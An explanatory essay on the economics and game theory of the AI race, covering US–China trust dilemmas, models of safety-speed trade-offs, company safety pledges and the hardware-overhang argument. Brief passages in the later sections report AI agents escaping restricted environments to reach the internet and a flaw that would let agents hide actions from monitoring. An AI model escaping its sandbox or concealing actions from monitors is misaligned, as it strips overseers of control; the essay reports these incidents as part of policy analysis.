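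The formula doesn't include the harm from losing, so fear of Chinese domination can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make trust harder. In the second table, the United States should refrain if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that China will. If the harm from losing is 50 points instead of 10, that threshold rises to about 71 percent. The fears of Aschenbrenner and Anthropic therefore raise how confident the United States must be that China will refrain, which is why verification matters so much to people who want an agreement.

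Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the fear of losing to China outweighs the fear of losing control of AI. Suppose American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if they refrain there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If they think Chinese supremacy would be as bad as human extinction, they will build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than Chinese supremacy would accept a much higher risk of China cheating.

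The tables also assume that a second racer doesn't increase the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because competitors cut corners. If the chance of catastrophe rose from 20 percent with one builder to 30 percent with two, the United States would do better to stay out of the race (−26) than to join it (−27), even if China builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races may convince its rival that it has to race as well.

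Their own tables favor restraint less than they suggest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a country slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage it. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and still does better by racing if its rival races, so a cautious government would race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only if racing alone is worth less than 3. Their arguments support a further cut, since a lone racer can also lose control of its AI.

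Sanctions and threats would also lower that payoff. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they worry that if cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would be left.

### What keeps restraint stable

The size of the lead also affects these choices. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe enough, both race, because each can hope to win by cutting corners. If they fear it more, they face a trust dilemma, and if they fear it more still, both pause regardless of what the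 other does. When the contest is unequal, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A wide American lead might therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade China to do the same.

Real rivals also watch each other and adjust, which a game with a single decision can't capture. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm raises its capability at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety improves at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α*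 with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time jumps from zero to a constant *λ* as soon as either firm gets ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race and can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety.
- If *λ* is between this value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
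- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The lower one is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing, and the higher one is what a single firm gains by speeding up while its rival's behavior stays the same. Between the two thresholds, the firms face a trust dilemma. Below 0.5, they face no dilemma because they earn more by racing, even after allowing for the risk. Faster progress on safety lowers both thresholds, so safety work can make restraint easier to sustain as well as making AI safer.

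Secrecy has the opposite effect. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, it can race and gain a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds. When *g* is 0.5, a year of secrecy gives it a lead worth six months of full-speed work. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay in detection is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it with embedded evaluators, as in Amodei's plan. Between the United States and China, such evaluators would have to work inside a rival's laboratories, or governments would need some other way to check each other's progress.

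Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. Arms-control verification has worked under these conditions in the past. But their description fits a secret government program better than it fits AI in 2026, when the most capable models are commercial products and companies use the same models to develop the next ones.

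## The case for keeping careful developers in front

The American companies racing China are also racing one another, and they are not equally careful. Some people who fear AI have concluded that the careful ones should stay in front, even if keeping them there makes AI arrive somewhat sooner. The argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build very capable AI, whatever any single company does.
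2. The chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the first builder is.
3. A careful company at the front can study the strongest models, set norms that others follow, and spend its lead on safety work before going further.
4. Speeding up a careful company is therefore worthwhile, even if it speeds up the whole field a little.

Deciding how much general speed-up is acceptable requires an estimate of how much time it is worth giving up for a careful developer to finish first. In *hunterjay's shortform*, the LessWrong commenter hunterjay guessed that Anthropic reaching recursive self-improvement before its nearest rival would be worth about two years, so Anthropic's Claude getting there in 2027 would be as safe as Google's Gemini getting there in 2029. The commenter admits to having made up the number, but it can illustrate the calculation. If funding a careful company raises its chance of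 finishing first by 10 percentage points, the gain is worth a tenth of two years, or about two and a half months. The funding does net harm if it brings recursive self-improvement forward by more than that.

A careful developer's lead does not necessarily make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the unilateralist's curse, in which many parties can act alone and the least cautious one determines the outcome. If a careless company can build the same system six months after a careful one, the careful company has only postponed the danger, unless it uses those months to develop protections that its rivals adopt or that work against AI built by others.

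### What the founders wrote

People who worried about the dangers of AI helped start all three best-known AI laboratories. DeepMind came first, in 2010. Its stated mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, so its case for building AI rested mainly on the benefits. But Shane Legg, one of its founders, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. When the founders sold the company to Google, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology.

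OpenAI's founders made the argument more directly. In 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter adds that advocating for safety is not enough, and that the company has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. Fearing that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The promise follows from the argument, which applies equally to any careful company.

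Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and put more weight on research. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company argued that the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers would need access to the strongest models. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in 2023, when other companies' public models had nearly caught up. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Google was hurrying to respond, so Anthropic's decision to wait had delayed the chatbot boom by a few months at most.

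Anthropic has also tried to shape the law. Amodei says the company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he now wants mandatory outside testing of large models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the release of models that failed. Such rules apply to careless companies as well as careful ones. Nobody knows whether legislators would have passed the existing laws without support from a company at the frontier.

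The main difficulty with the argument is that starting a careful company adds a competitor. This happened when people who distrusted Google and DeepMind founded OpenAI, and again when some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. A new company speeds up its rivals by showing investors that the technology sells and by threatening to take customers. Even if it keeps its research secret, anyone can see what its products do. The benefit of a careful entrant therefore has to be larger than the harm from its rivals' reactions.

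### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reaction in a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

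A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens 1/*n* of the time. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which gives

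*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80 percent. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it worries less about what would happen if it did.

Information about capabilities makes this worse. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble. When everyone knows everything, the leader cuts safety just enough that the runner-up gives up trying to overtake it, so the danger is greatest when the two are close. The formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 1:

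| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

This appears to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. But the teams here choose once and have no agreement to enforce, so they use information only to judge how cautious they can be. Firms that have agreed to go slowly also need information to catch cheats.

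Adding teams can lower the risk. If capability matters much more than cutting corners (*μ* = 5), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

All these teams have the same motives, so none is careful by nature. The founders' argument is about a different kind of team, one that takes complete precautions whatever its rivals do. Adding such a team to the model, again with *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no information about capabilities, gives the following results:

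| Who is in the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One ordinary team | 0% |
| One ordinary team and one careful team | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams and one careful team | 50% |

The careful team does harm if it enters a field with only one other team, because that team had no reason to rush before and now cuts its safety to 0.82. If it replaces an ordinary team in a two-team race, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to 12 percent, even though the careful team wins only a third of the time. If it joins two ordinary teams, it changes almost nothing, because it wins less than 4 percent of the time. The founders' argument therefore supports turning an existing company into a careful one much more strongly than founding another.

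A small head start for the careful team can be worse than none. Suppose it races one ordinary team and gets a bonus equal to half the range of capabilities. The chance of disaster rises from 12 percent to 25 percent, because the ordinary team cuts its safety to 0.5 to keep up. The chance falls to 15 percent with a bonus equal to the whole range, and to 5 percent with one and a half times the range. A lead that nobody can close removes the danger. These figures are for the greatest enmity that the model allows, and a rival that minded losing less would reduce its safety by a smaller amount.

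### When more money makes a race safer

AI companies have to divide limited staff and computing power between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

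They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though winning has a negative expected value. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 points to the winner and nothing to the other firms, that a catastrophe takes 100 points from every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins. The winner expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a loser expects −20, because it suffers just as much from a catastrophe, so winning is still 8 points better than losing. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the work (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

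Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average. If there are fewer firms than a critical number, it also makes AGI safer, presumably because firms that expect to benefit from AGI spend some of the money on protecting that benefit. If there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. This result doesn't cover the founders' proposal, in which only one careful firm gets more money. But it implies that extra investment in the whole field, which a successful careful company tends to attract, does more harm when there are many competitors.

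A public project designed to put safety first is the closest thing in the model to the careful company the founders had in mind. It can offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more cautious, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it improves welfare only in some circumstances. A government doesn't need to make a profit from its project, whereas a private company would have to convince its rivals that it will stay cautious even when caution costs money. If it can, then in the model its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

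*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful result. In its model, the risk of catastrophe is part of every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so even an enormous danger doesn't slow anyone down. This is plausible if catastrophe is equally likely whoever builds AI and however they build it. But if a company's own speed adds to the danger, the company has at least some reason to hold back.

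### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong that reason is. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they all followed a rule that served their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent.

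The large gap comes from what each laboratory counts when it considers waiting another month. Under the common rule, the month is worth waiting if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent, the monthly rate *r* at which the laboratories discount the future. A racing laboratory demands a reduction of

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* measures how much arriving a month earlier improves the odds of commercial leadership, and *π* is that prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The first term is *N* times as large as under the common rule because each laboratory bears only one *N*th of the harm that its speed causes. The second is the gain from taking the prize from others. With *N* = 3, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the common rule's figure.

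A careful entrant raises this threshold for everyone. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures assume that, at a given speed, additional laboratories add no danger. If each one does add danger, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

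Suppose that one of the three companies stops almost all of its capability research, as the common rule would require. Its rivals cut the share of their computing power that they spend on such research from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57 percent. That is a large reduction for one company to achieve, and 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. But by Gan's formulas, the company would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. It would also lose its place at the front, and with it the access to the strongest models that was one of the reasons for being there.

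Setting norms works better in this model. If every laboratory spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent, even though they would race faster in response. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

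The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project. Gan chose *κ* so that the race would match an assumed speed, and he leaves out the money that laboratories earn from customers during the race. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the rule still helps, but by much less.

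### Whether careful companies stay careful

The founders' argument also assumes that a careful company will remain careful once it has investors and close rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe a ratchet in which each team repeatedly lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its best-known pledge, which was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The founders made the same argument, and Gan's result for a lone laboratory gives it some support. But large leads are rare, so the condition excuses the company from pausing in a close race, when the temptation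 to neglect safety is strongest. A pledge that lapses when keeping it would hurt the company also gives rivals little reason to slow down in return.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its latest AI Safety Index. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts," according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). According to the Korean report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), the institute found that all four had weakened or dropped the internal red lines at which they had promised to halt development. The institute feared that this would push other companies to lower their own standards.

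The same index gives some support to the idea that developers differ. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on six subjects, using public data and what the companies told them. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI and the French company Mistral failed. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so low grades may partly reflect the lack of a response. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its open models, which anyone can download and modify. No company earned an A on any subject, and the evaluators called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate." It is better to have a C+ company in front than one that failed, but how much better depends on whether its precautions would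 be enough for much more capable systems.

Companies have held back even when it put them at some disadvantage. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws. OpenAI paused training in August after the Hugging Face breach and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Anthropic's six-week delay in November went beyond what its new policy required, since the company had no large lead.

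OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause improved security, but it was short and, like the one in August, it followed an incident. Neither pause shows that a company would give up a lead because of a danger it only predicts.

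Outsiders now have somewhat better means of checking. Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

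## The case for spending early to smooth the takeoff

Unlike the arguments from rivalry, the argument from overhang would still apply if there were only one developer, because it is about how abruptly AI becomes dangerous. According to this argument, heavy early spending brings human-level AI sooner but slows progress beyond that level, and the slower progress is worth more than the time lost.

### How early spending could slow the final climb

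A developer's computing power depends on how much money it spends and how much computing each dollar buys. Chips get cheaper even if nobody spends heavily on AI, because buyers of phones, servers and video games also pay for better chips. A comment at AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, contrasts this with technologies that mainly need their own research, which have little catching up to do after a pause. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 256 in twenty years, and a $7 trillion project would then cost about $27 billion. Researchers with small budgets also keep finding better methods.

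All of this becomes available at once when somebody decides to spend. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years and that the world will raise its annual spending on AI a thousandfold, but no further. AI reaches human level when developers have 4,000 times as much computing power as at the start, and becomes superintelligent at 16,000 times. In one world, spending climbs to its limit over the first five years. In another, it stays flat for eight years and then makes the same climb in two. These invented numbers give the following dates:

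| | Spending rises early | Spending rises late |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI** | Year 5 | Year 9.6 |
| **Superintelligence** | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| **Length of takeoff** | 5 years | About 4.5 months |

The early spenders can't raise their budgets after year five, so from then on they progress only as fast as chips improve. They get five years with human-level AI before superintelligence arrives, and they lose nothing at the end.

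This overstates the case for haste, because heavy spending would also pay for better chips. If chips improved twice as fast after year five, superintelligence would arrive in year 7.5. The takeoff would still last two and a half years, much longer than 4.5 months, but the world would have two and a half years less in total. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more useful time is during the takeoff than before it.

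In practice, the number of chip factories may limit growth. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a May 2026 essay, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because factories could switch from other chips to AI chips. It also reports a common expectation that AI will take up most advanced chipmaking by 2030, after which its computing power can't keep growing at the present rate. Memory may run short sooner, since one analyst expects AI to use 69 percent of the main type in 2027. If so, early spending has used up much of the spare manufacturing capacity, though this doesn't establish whether progress in capability will be smoother as a result.

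### Unused chips and inefficient methods

People use "overhang" to mean two things. One is the unused computing power in the example above, which is roughly how AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term. The other is the room for better methods to get more out of chips already running AI.

Spending uses up the first kind, and research uses up the second. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, guessed that OpenAI's reasoning might rest partly on research. He supposed that people could probably cope with an AI that had an IQ of 200 but perhaps not one with an IQ of 1,000, so they should want as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the easy improvements, the weaker AI needs far more chips to become the stronger one. Chips cost money and take time to assemble, and people would probably notice a rogue AI ordering a giant computer. If researchers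 haven't found the easy improvements, the AI could find them itself and improve quickly without anyone noticing.

Using every available chip doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a hypothetical AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power but is smart enough to invent better algorithms and chips. Thousands of faster AIs might soon follow. A modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human runs on about as much as a large light bulb, which suggests that AI could become far more efficient.

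Training also takes much more computing power than running the finished model. A reader of AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run a copy on about eight. If so, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. Even a company that uses all its chips for training would therefore have a large overhang when training ends.

### Altman's statement and the case behind it

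In his 2023 statement, Altman gave two reasons for preferring short timelines: overhang, and that short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination." Even then, OpenAI's case for haste included slowing down later, since it expected that it and its most advanced rivals might someday have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

The statement gave little of the reasoning. Hadshar and Lintz tried to supply it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, although they had not spoken to Altman and did not fully accept the conclusion. Their reconstruction has four steps:

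1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast or jumpy one.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through short timelines and a slow takeoff safely.

They add "continuous" because a takeoff can be slow overall and still contain a dangerous jump. If each generation of AI is only a little better than the last, researchers can use the older models to help make the next ones safe. After a large jump, the older models could be too weak to check the new system.

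The argument depends mostly on the second step. Hadshar and Lintz concede that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, so haste makes sense only if that combination is hard to get. They think it may be, partly because a few Western companies can coordinate more easily than a larger, more international group. They also fear that new chip technology, a sudden rush of investment or the end of a moratorium could release a large overhang later.

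The third step determines how much early time is worth giving up for a longer takeoff. The fourth depends mostly on how hard it is to align AI, and Hadshar and Lintz say it is the step they understand least. They hope companies can use models too weak to be dangerous to help align slightly stronger ones, and then repeat this.

An objection to the second step is that short timelines don't necessarily mean a small overhang. If a new method had produced AGI in 2024, companies would still have had plenty of room to buy more chips, and capability could have jumped when they did. An early arrival reduces the overhang only if it comes from using up the spare capacity. Timelines of the same length can also lead to very different takeoffs, as when AGI arrives after ten years of steady work rather than after nine years of inactivity and one frantic year.

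### Christiano's exchange rate

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who had worked on early language models at OpenAI, found it plausible that making AI look one year more advanced now would bring highly capable AI only half a year closer. Highly capable AI also depends on better chips, more investment, more people learning the field and companies building products. A year's extra progress on AI speeds these up by less than a year.

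The world therefore loses a year of early time and regains half a year of later time through slower progress. If a later year is twice as valuable as a present one, the two amounts are equal. In general, let *r* be the fraction of a year regained later for each year lost now, and *v* the value of a later year relative to a present one. Haste pays if

*r* × *v* > 1.

The table shows the net gain from moving AI ahead by one year, measured in present years:

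| Later time regained | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 | *v* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **3 months** | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| **6 months** | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| **9 months** | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |

A reader of Hadshar and Lintz reached the same ratio by considering a pause. If better algorithms and better chips contribute equally to progress, and a pause stops only the work on algorithms, then a six-month delay now loses about three months later. This is also a rough guess, and it assumes that work on chips continues unchanged.

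The value of later time is just as uncertain. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was no more than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller. If later work is ten times as valuable, hastening AI progress would be worthwhile even if it added only a little over a tenth as much time later as it removed now. But Alexander reported that the alignment researchers he knew already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. One told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

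Christiano judged that faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. Developers might then have reached the capabilities of 2023 by 2018, but further scaling would have been slower and people would have had longer to respond to the danger.

The formula explains why such a turning point should exist. A later year can be worth many present ones when dangerous AI is far away. Once it is close, the present year is itself a late one, so *v* is near 1, and hastening progress does harm whenever it adds less time later than it removes now. Amodei's claim that the models of 2026 are a gold mine for safety research implies that *v* is lower now than in 2023.

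Christiano was unsure about the date of the turning point. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide that speeding up progress in 2023 had been worth it, because really good safety work might begin only with stronger systems. He was more confident that overhang makes haste less harmful than it looks, which can be true even when haste does more harm than good.

### Whether the lost time comes back

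Christiano's calculation depends on getting some of the time back. AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a laboratory pauses and then resumes. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the laboratory quickly catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old speed, so a one-year pause delays everything by a year. If we apply these models to haste, a head start disappears before the end in the first (*r* = 1) and lasts in the second (*r* = 0). AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two.

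Several feedback loops make full catch-up unlikely. Better AI brings in revenue, investors and talented staff, helps with research and generates data for the next model. A company also learns from each large training run how to carry out a larger one. These effects would make a head start last longer, and if they are strong enough, a year of haste now could bring the end forward by more than a year.

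Conjecture, an AI safety company, made a similar point in its reply to Christiano. It argued that small advances compound. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and that money grows by 20 percent a year, it becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years. Rohin Shah replied that compounding alone doesn't shorten timelines any further. If capability *C* grows exponentially, so that

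*dC*/*dt* = *kC*,

then a breakthrough worth one year of normal progress makes every later milestone arrive exactly one year earlier. The gap in capability keeps widening, but the gap in time stays the same. Shah's reply answers Conjecture's claim about compounding, but it doesn't help Christiano, because an exponential curve gives no time back either. To get half a year back, other inputs have to hold progress up later.

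Conjecture also denied that anyone can separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model reason step by step to get better answers. Conjecture said a small circle of people knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and that this delay slowed progress considerably. Christiano doubted the delay had mattered. He thought the trick spread when models became smart enough to benefit from it, and that researchers would have tried it anyway.

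Shah agreed that using up an overhang means discovering capabilities, but said the purpose was to discover them now instead of all at once later. That works only if the capabilities aren't dangerous yet. If an overhang were all that separated humanity from AGI, using it up would bring AGI. Conjecture thought nobody could tell how close the danger was, because a technique that is safe with one model may not be safe with the next.

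Conjecture's broadest objection was that AI progress might have taken a different course. It didn't think large general-purpose language models were inevitable, and blamed GPT-2 and GPT-3 for making them dominant. If safer kinds of AI were possible, early spending on language models steered the field away from them, as well as using up an overhang that others would have used anyway. This objection was stronger before the industry committed to language models, since stopping now would not undo that choice.

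A pause also creates less overhang than it might seem. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that if companies stop large training runs, they have less reason to buy chips, chipmakers invest less and fewer people enter the field. Many of these losses take years to reverse. A pause would shorten a two-year takeoff only if companies then used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year. But a pause limited to the largest training runs might barely reduce demand for chips, because existing models already make money. This objection has become stronger in 2026, as customers want more computing power than the industry can supply.

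The risk also depends on the form of the restriction. AI Impacts notes that an overhang is dangerous only if companies evade a limit on computing power or the limit ends suddenly. A limit that rises gradually would avoid much of the jump. Making chips more expensive or slowing the spread of new ideas need not create this kind of overhang.

### The objection from Altman's chip plans

In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. This was hard to reconcile with his statement from a year before. If a shortage of chips is what will slow the takeoff, making far more of them removes that constraint.

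OpenAI has greatly expanded its computing power since then. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman at a vast data center site in Texas, which he called "a small fraction of what we're building." *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* concludes that overhang had been an excuse for rushing. That may be true of Altman, but his conduct doesn't show whether the overhang argument is sound. Anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to oppose his chip plans.

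The best defense of those plans is that companies use the new chips immediately. Altman said in Texas that even all the planned capacity would not meet the demand for ChatGPT. Developers would also learn from each larger system as they built it. One defender added that chips designed for today's kind of AI might not be able to run a very different and more dangerous kind.

The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this argument wrongly compares a world with heavy spending on AI to one where nobody spends until chips are very cheap. He would instead ask what happens if OpenAI does everything else the same but doesn't expand chipmaking. Compared with that world, building the extra factories makes more chips available for the final rise in AI capabilities, because chips that serve customers now can later train or run a more dangerous system.

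Byrnes used two thought experiments to show that bringing AI forward doesn't always slow the takeoff. If a century of progress in everything happened overnight, the takeoff would take a day. If everyone hibernated for twenty years, AI would arrive twenty years later and the takeoff would be no faster. Hastening AI slows the takeoff only if some other input remains scarce and holds progress back near the end. Someone who wants a slow takeoff should therefore speed up everything except that scarce input.

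Christiano's reasoning also counts against building chip factories sooner. He thought that delaying a simple trick now gains little time, because researchers would find it quickly later. A chip factory takes years to build, so nobody could make up for its absence as easily. The same applies to power supply. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) describes energy as the binding constraint on building chips, so removing that constraint would also leave less to slow the takeoff.

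### Whether anyone can choose a slow takeoff

A company can choose to spend more, but it can't simply choose a slow takeoff. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Hadshar and Lintz agreed that nobody can choose the speed directly, and that companies have more control over when AI arrives.

The reader nevertheless thought haste might be worthwhile, and compared two possible worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity has a 1 percent chance of survival if companies hold back and none if they accelerate. In the other, overhang matters a lot and alignment is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5 percent to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration, compared with 3 percent with restraint.

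Nearly all of that advantage comes from the guess that acceleration improves the odds tenfold in the second world. If acceleration instead lowers the chance of survival from 20 to 10 percent in the first world and raises it from 50 to 55 percent in the second, restraint gives a slightly better overall chance, 35 percent against 32.5 percent. The possibility of a fast takeoff matters more when safety work could still help in that world. Altman himself said in early 2025 that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago," according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*.

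The plan also depends on what companies do near the end. Alexander pointed out that wanting society to adapt gradually is a reason to release each model only after people have learned from the last one, not to release them as fast as possible. He doubted that companies that had raced to the threshold would then start behaving responsibly and give up lucrative products.

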